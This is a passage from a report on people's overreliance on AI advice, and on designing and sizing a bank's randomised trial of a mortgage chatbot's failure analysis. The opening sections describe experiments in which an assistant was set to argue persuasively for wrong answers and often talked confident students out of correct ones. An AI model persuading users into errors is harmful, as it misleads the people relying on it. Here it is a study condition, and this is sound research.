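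On the first four questions, the assistant was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and there the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind in conversation.

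| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. The ten-point gap between them was not statistically significant. With feedback, students learned to tell the two assistants apart.

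But the assistant was wrong on the last question in every case, so all four figures are rates of overreliance. Of the students who had seen a helpful assistant proved right four times, two-thirds then let it persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Feedback taught them which assistant to believe. A failure analysis is supposed to help with a different skill, judging which answers to believe.

The pattern was similar when people were unsure of the answer. In two earlier experiments, students had little confidence about the last question, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. Without feedback, it persuaded them 88% to 90% of the time, whatever its record. With feedback, it persuaded them 95% of the time if it had been right four times, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong four times. Students in that last group often followed its advice even though they rated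 its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

Students showed one sign of good judgement without feedback. On the first four questions of the 420-student experiment, where students had also started out confident, the assistant persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Students resisted many of its false claims, but this did not make them warier of it later.

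Each experiment lasted one session, participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the assistant was trying to persuade them. Unintentional mistakes by a mortgage chatbot might be easier or harder to spot. Still, the experiments have several implications for the bank's trial.

Participants should not learn the right answers until the trial is over. Otherwise they would adjust to the chatbot's record, which real buyers can't do, and the bank could mistake the effect of this feedback for an effect of the failure analysis. The order of right and wrong advice should be random, because people may treat a first mistake differently after a long run of good advice. Participants should talk to the chatbot rather than read a summary, since conversations changed students' minds on the last question 42% of the time, compared with 17% for one-line hints.

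When outcomes arrive late, a company also can't rely on its users to notice bad advice. The bank would see few complaints and plenty of returning customers with a good chatbot, but also with a bad one whose mistakes haven't surfaced yet. Experts have to grade a sample of the advice instead.

The bank could also give new users some early feedback by showing them a few old cases with known results. These should include cases where the chatbot was wrong, and say what kind of mistake it made. If the bank showed only successes, buyers might end up like the students in the 67% group, with good reason to trust the chatbot but no way to guard against its next error. A caveat that directs the buyer to the list of charges gives more useful feedback, because it concerns the buyer's current answer and arrives before the buyer signs.

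### Choosing the outcome and the stopping rule in advance

A trial like this produces dozens of numbers, and some will look good by chance. Under CONSORT (2025), a reporting standard for randomised trials, researchers should state their primary outcome in advance, including how and when they will measure it. They should also state the assumptions behind the sample size and any rules for stopping early.

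The bank's primary outcome should be discrimination, averaged over the four weeks. The used-car experiment shows what can go wrong with the more obvious choice, the share of correct decisions. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications, each with an explanation.

| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
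|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions rose by a statistically significant five percentage points, but Mishra and colleagues concluded that people had simply become more willing to agree with the AI. Accepting all of its advice would have led to correct decisions 75% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes that taking more advice raises accuracy when an AI is more accurate than its users.

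Discrimination can also rise when people only become more cautious, so the bank should limit how far acceptance of right advice may fall, for example to five points. It should also fix the order of its comparisons, perhaps by testing the failure analysis against the answer alone first, and against the swapped text only if that succeeds. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% without a stricter threshold for each test.

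Looking at the results early and stopping when they become significant would raise the risk of a false positive. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. About 40% of the way through, 45 of 143 people had succeeded in one group and 29 of 143 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end the gap was still 16 people, but the groups were much larger, so it was no longer significant (p = 0.21).

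Several standard rules keep repeated looks at the data from raising the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence at early looks. With five equally spaced analyses, the Pocock rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very strict threshold and ends at about 0.04. For a four-week trial, one look halfway is enough, and the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are then about 0.005 at that look and 0.048 at the end.

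The bank can also stop for futility if the trial has little chance of succeeding, typically less than 10% to 20% given the results so far. This doesn't increase false positives, but it makes missing a real benefit more likely. A trial that stops halfway provides little evidence on whether any effect fades over time if nobody has yet reached the fourth week.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that people accept wrong advice 50% of the time without a failure analysis, and the bank wants to be able to detect a fall to 35%. If each person makes one independent decision about wrong advice, the number needed in each group is

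n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 170 people per group, or 1,020 for six groups.

These people must all see wrong advice. If each saw one randomly chosen recommendation and the chatbot was wrong 20% of the time, the bank would need 850 people per group to get 170 who saw wrong advice.

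It is cheaper to have each person review several files, but four decisions by one person tell the bank less than single decisions by four people. Someone who accepts one piece of wrong advice is likely to accept the next. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for students taught in groups, and it works equally well for decisions grouped by person. The number of decisions has to increase by the design effect,

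1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four pieces of wrong advice each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. The bank then needs 272 decisions per group, which 68 people can supply. If the correlation is 0.5, it needs 107 people.

A pilot is the best way to estimate the correlation. Published figures suggest that people differ a lot. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study, found that people without explanations accepted 62% of wrong recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between people. Mishra and colleagues found almost no variation between people in how often they decided correctly, but that measure may hide differences in how readily they accept advice. Someone who accepts everything does well when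 the advice is right and badly when it is wrong, and these effects partly cancel out.

A test on discrimination needs more people because it estimates two acceptance rates instead of one. Suppose each person makes one decision about right advice and one about wrong advice, all decisions are independent, and acceptance of right advice stays at 85%. The bank then needs 256 people per group instead of 167. If the failure analysis also lowers acceptance of right advice to 80%, discrimination improves by 10 points instead of 15, and the bank needs about 600 people per group.

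In the planned trial, each person sees 16 pieces of right advice, so the bank can measure precisely how often they accept it. A person's general readiness to accept advice raises their acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice, so subtracting one rate from the other removes much of its effect.

No simple formula covers all of this, so it is better to simulate the trial. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot of 57 people and used it to simulate trials with 100 to 500 participants. The study settled on 300, the size at which the simulated trials detected the expected effects more than 80% of the time.

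The bank's trial has to be large enough to measure fading. Each person sees only one piece of wrong advice in the fourth week, so with 68 people per group the bank would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in that week. The bank needs 170 people per group to finish the trial. With groups of that size, it could also detect a fall of about ten percentage points in the whole month's results.

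### What to do with the results

The table gives six invented results. In each, people who saw only the answer accepted 85% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. The pairs of figures show these two acceptance rates for the other versions. The savings use the earlier mortgage costs, $9,000 for accepting wrong advice and $1,500 for rejecting right advice, and assume the advice is right 80% of the time.

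| Own failure analysis (right / wrong advice accepted) | Most informative comparison | Saving per buyer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% / 35% | Swapped analysis: 80% / 47% | $258 | Keep |
| 84% / 48% | User-written analysis: 83% / 34% | $24 | Rewrite as questions for the buyer |
| 90% / 57% | Neutral text: 85% / 51% | −$66 | Rewrite around facts that would reverse the advice |
| 77% / 36% | Riskiest fifth of answers: 77% / 25%; all others: 77% / 47% | $156 | Show selectively |
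| 83% / 41% | Neutral text: 83% / 42% | $138 | Remove, and test a short pause |
| 70% / 42% | Swapped analysis: 70% / 43% | −$36 | Remove |

In the third row, the failure analysis works like the token objection and makes the chatbot more persuasive, so buyers accept more of the bad loans. In the fifth row, the failure analysis helps buyers, but a passage on how mortgages work helps them nearly as much, so they probably benefit from slowing down.

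The fourth row assumes that half of the chatbot's errors are in the 20% of answers it rates as riskiest. Showing the failure analysis only with those answers would raise the saving from $156 to $213, provided that buyers don't take a missing analysis as a sign that an answer is safe. The bank would have to test that separately, because everyone in this group saw a failure analysis with every answer.

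Real results have margins of error, so before the trial starts, the bank should choose the smallest saving that would justify the extra reading, say $50 per buyer. If the results are compatible with both a saving of $150 and a loss of $50, the bank needs more participants before it chooses a row.
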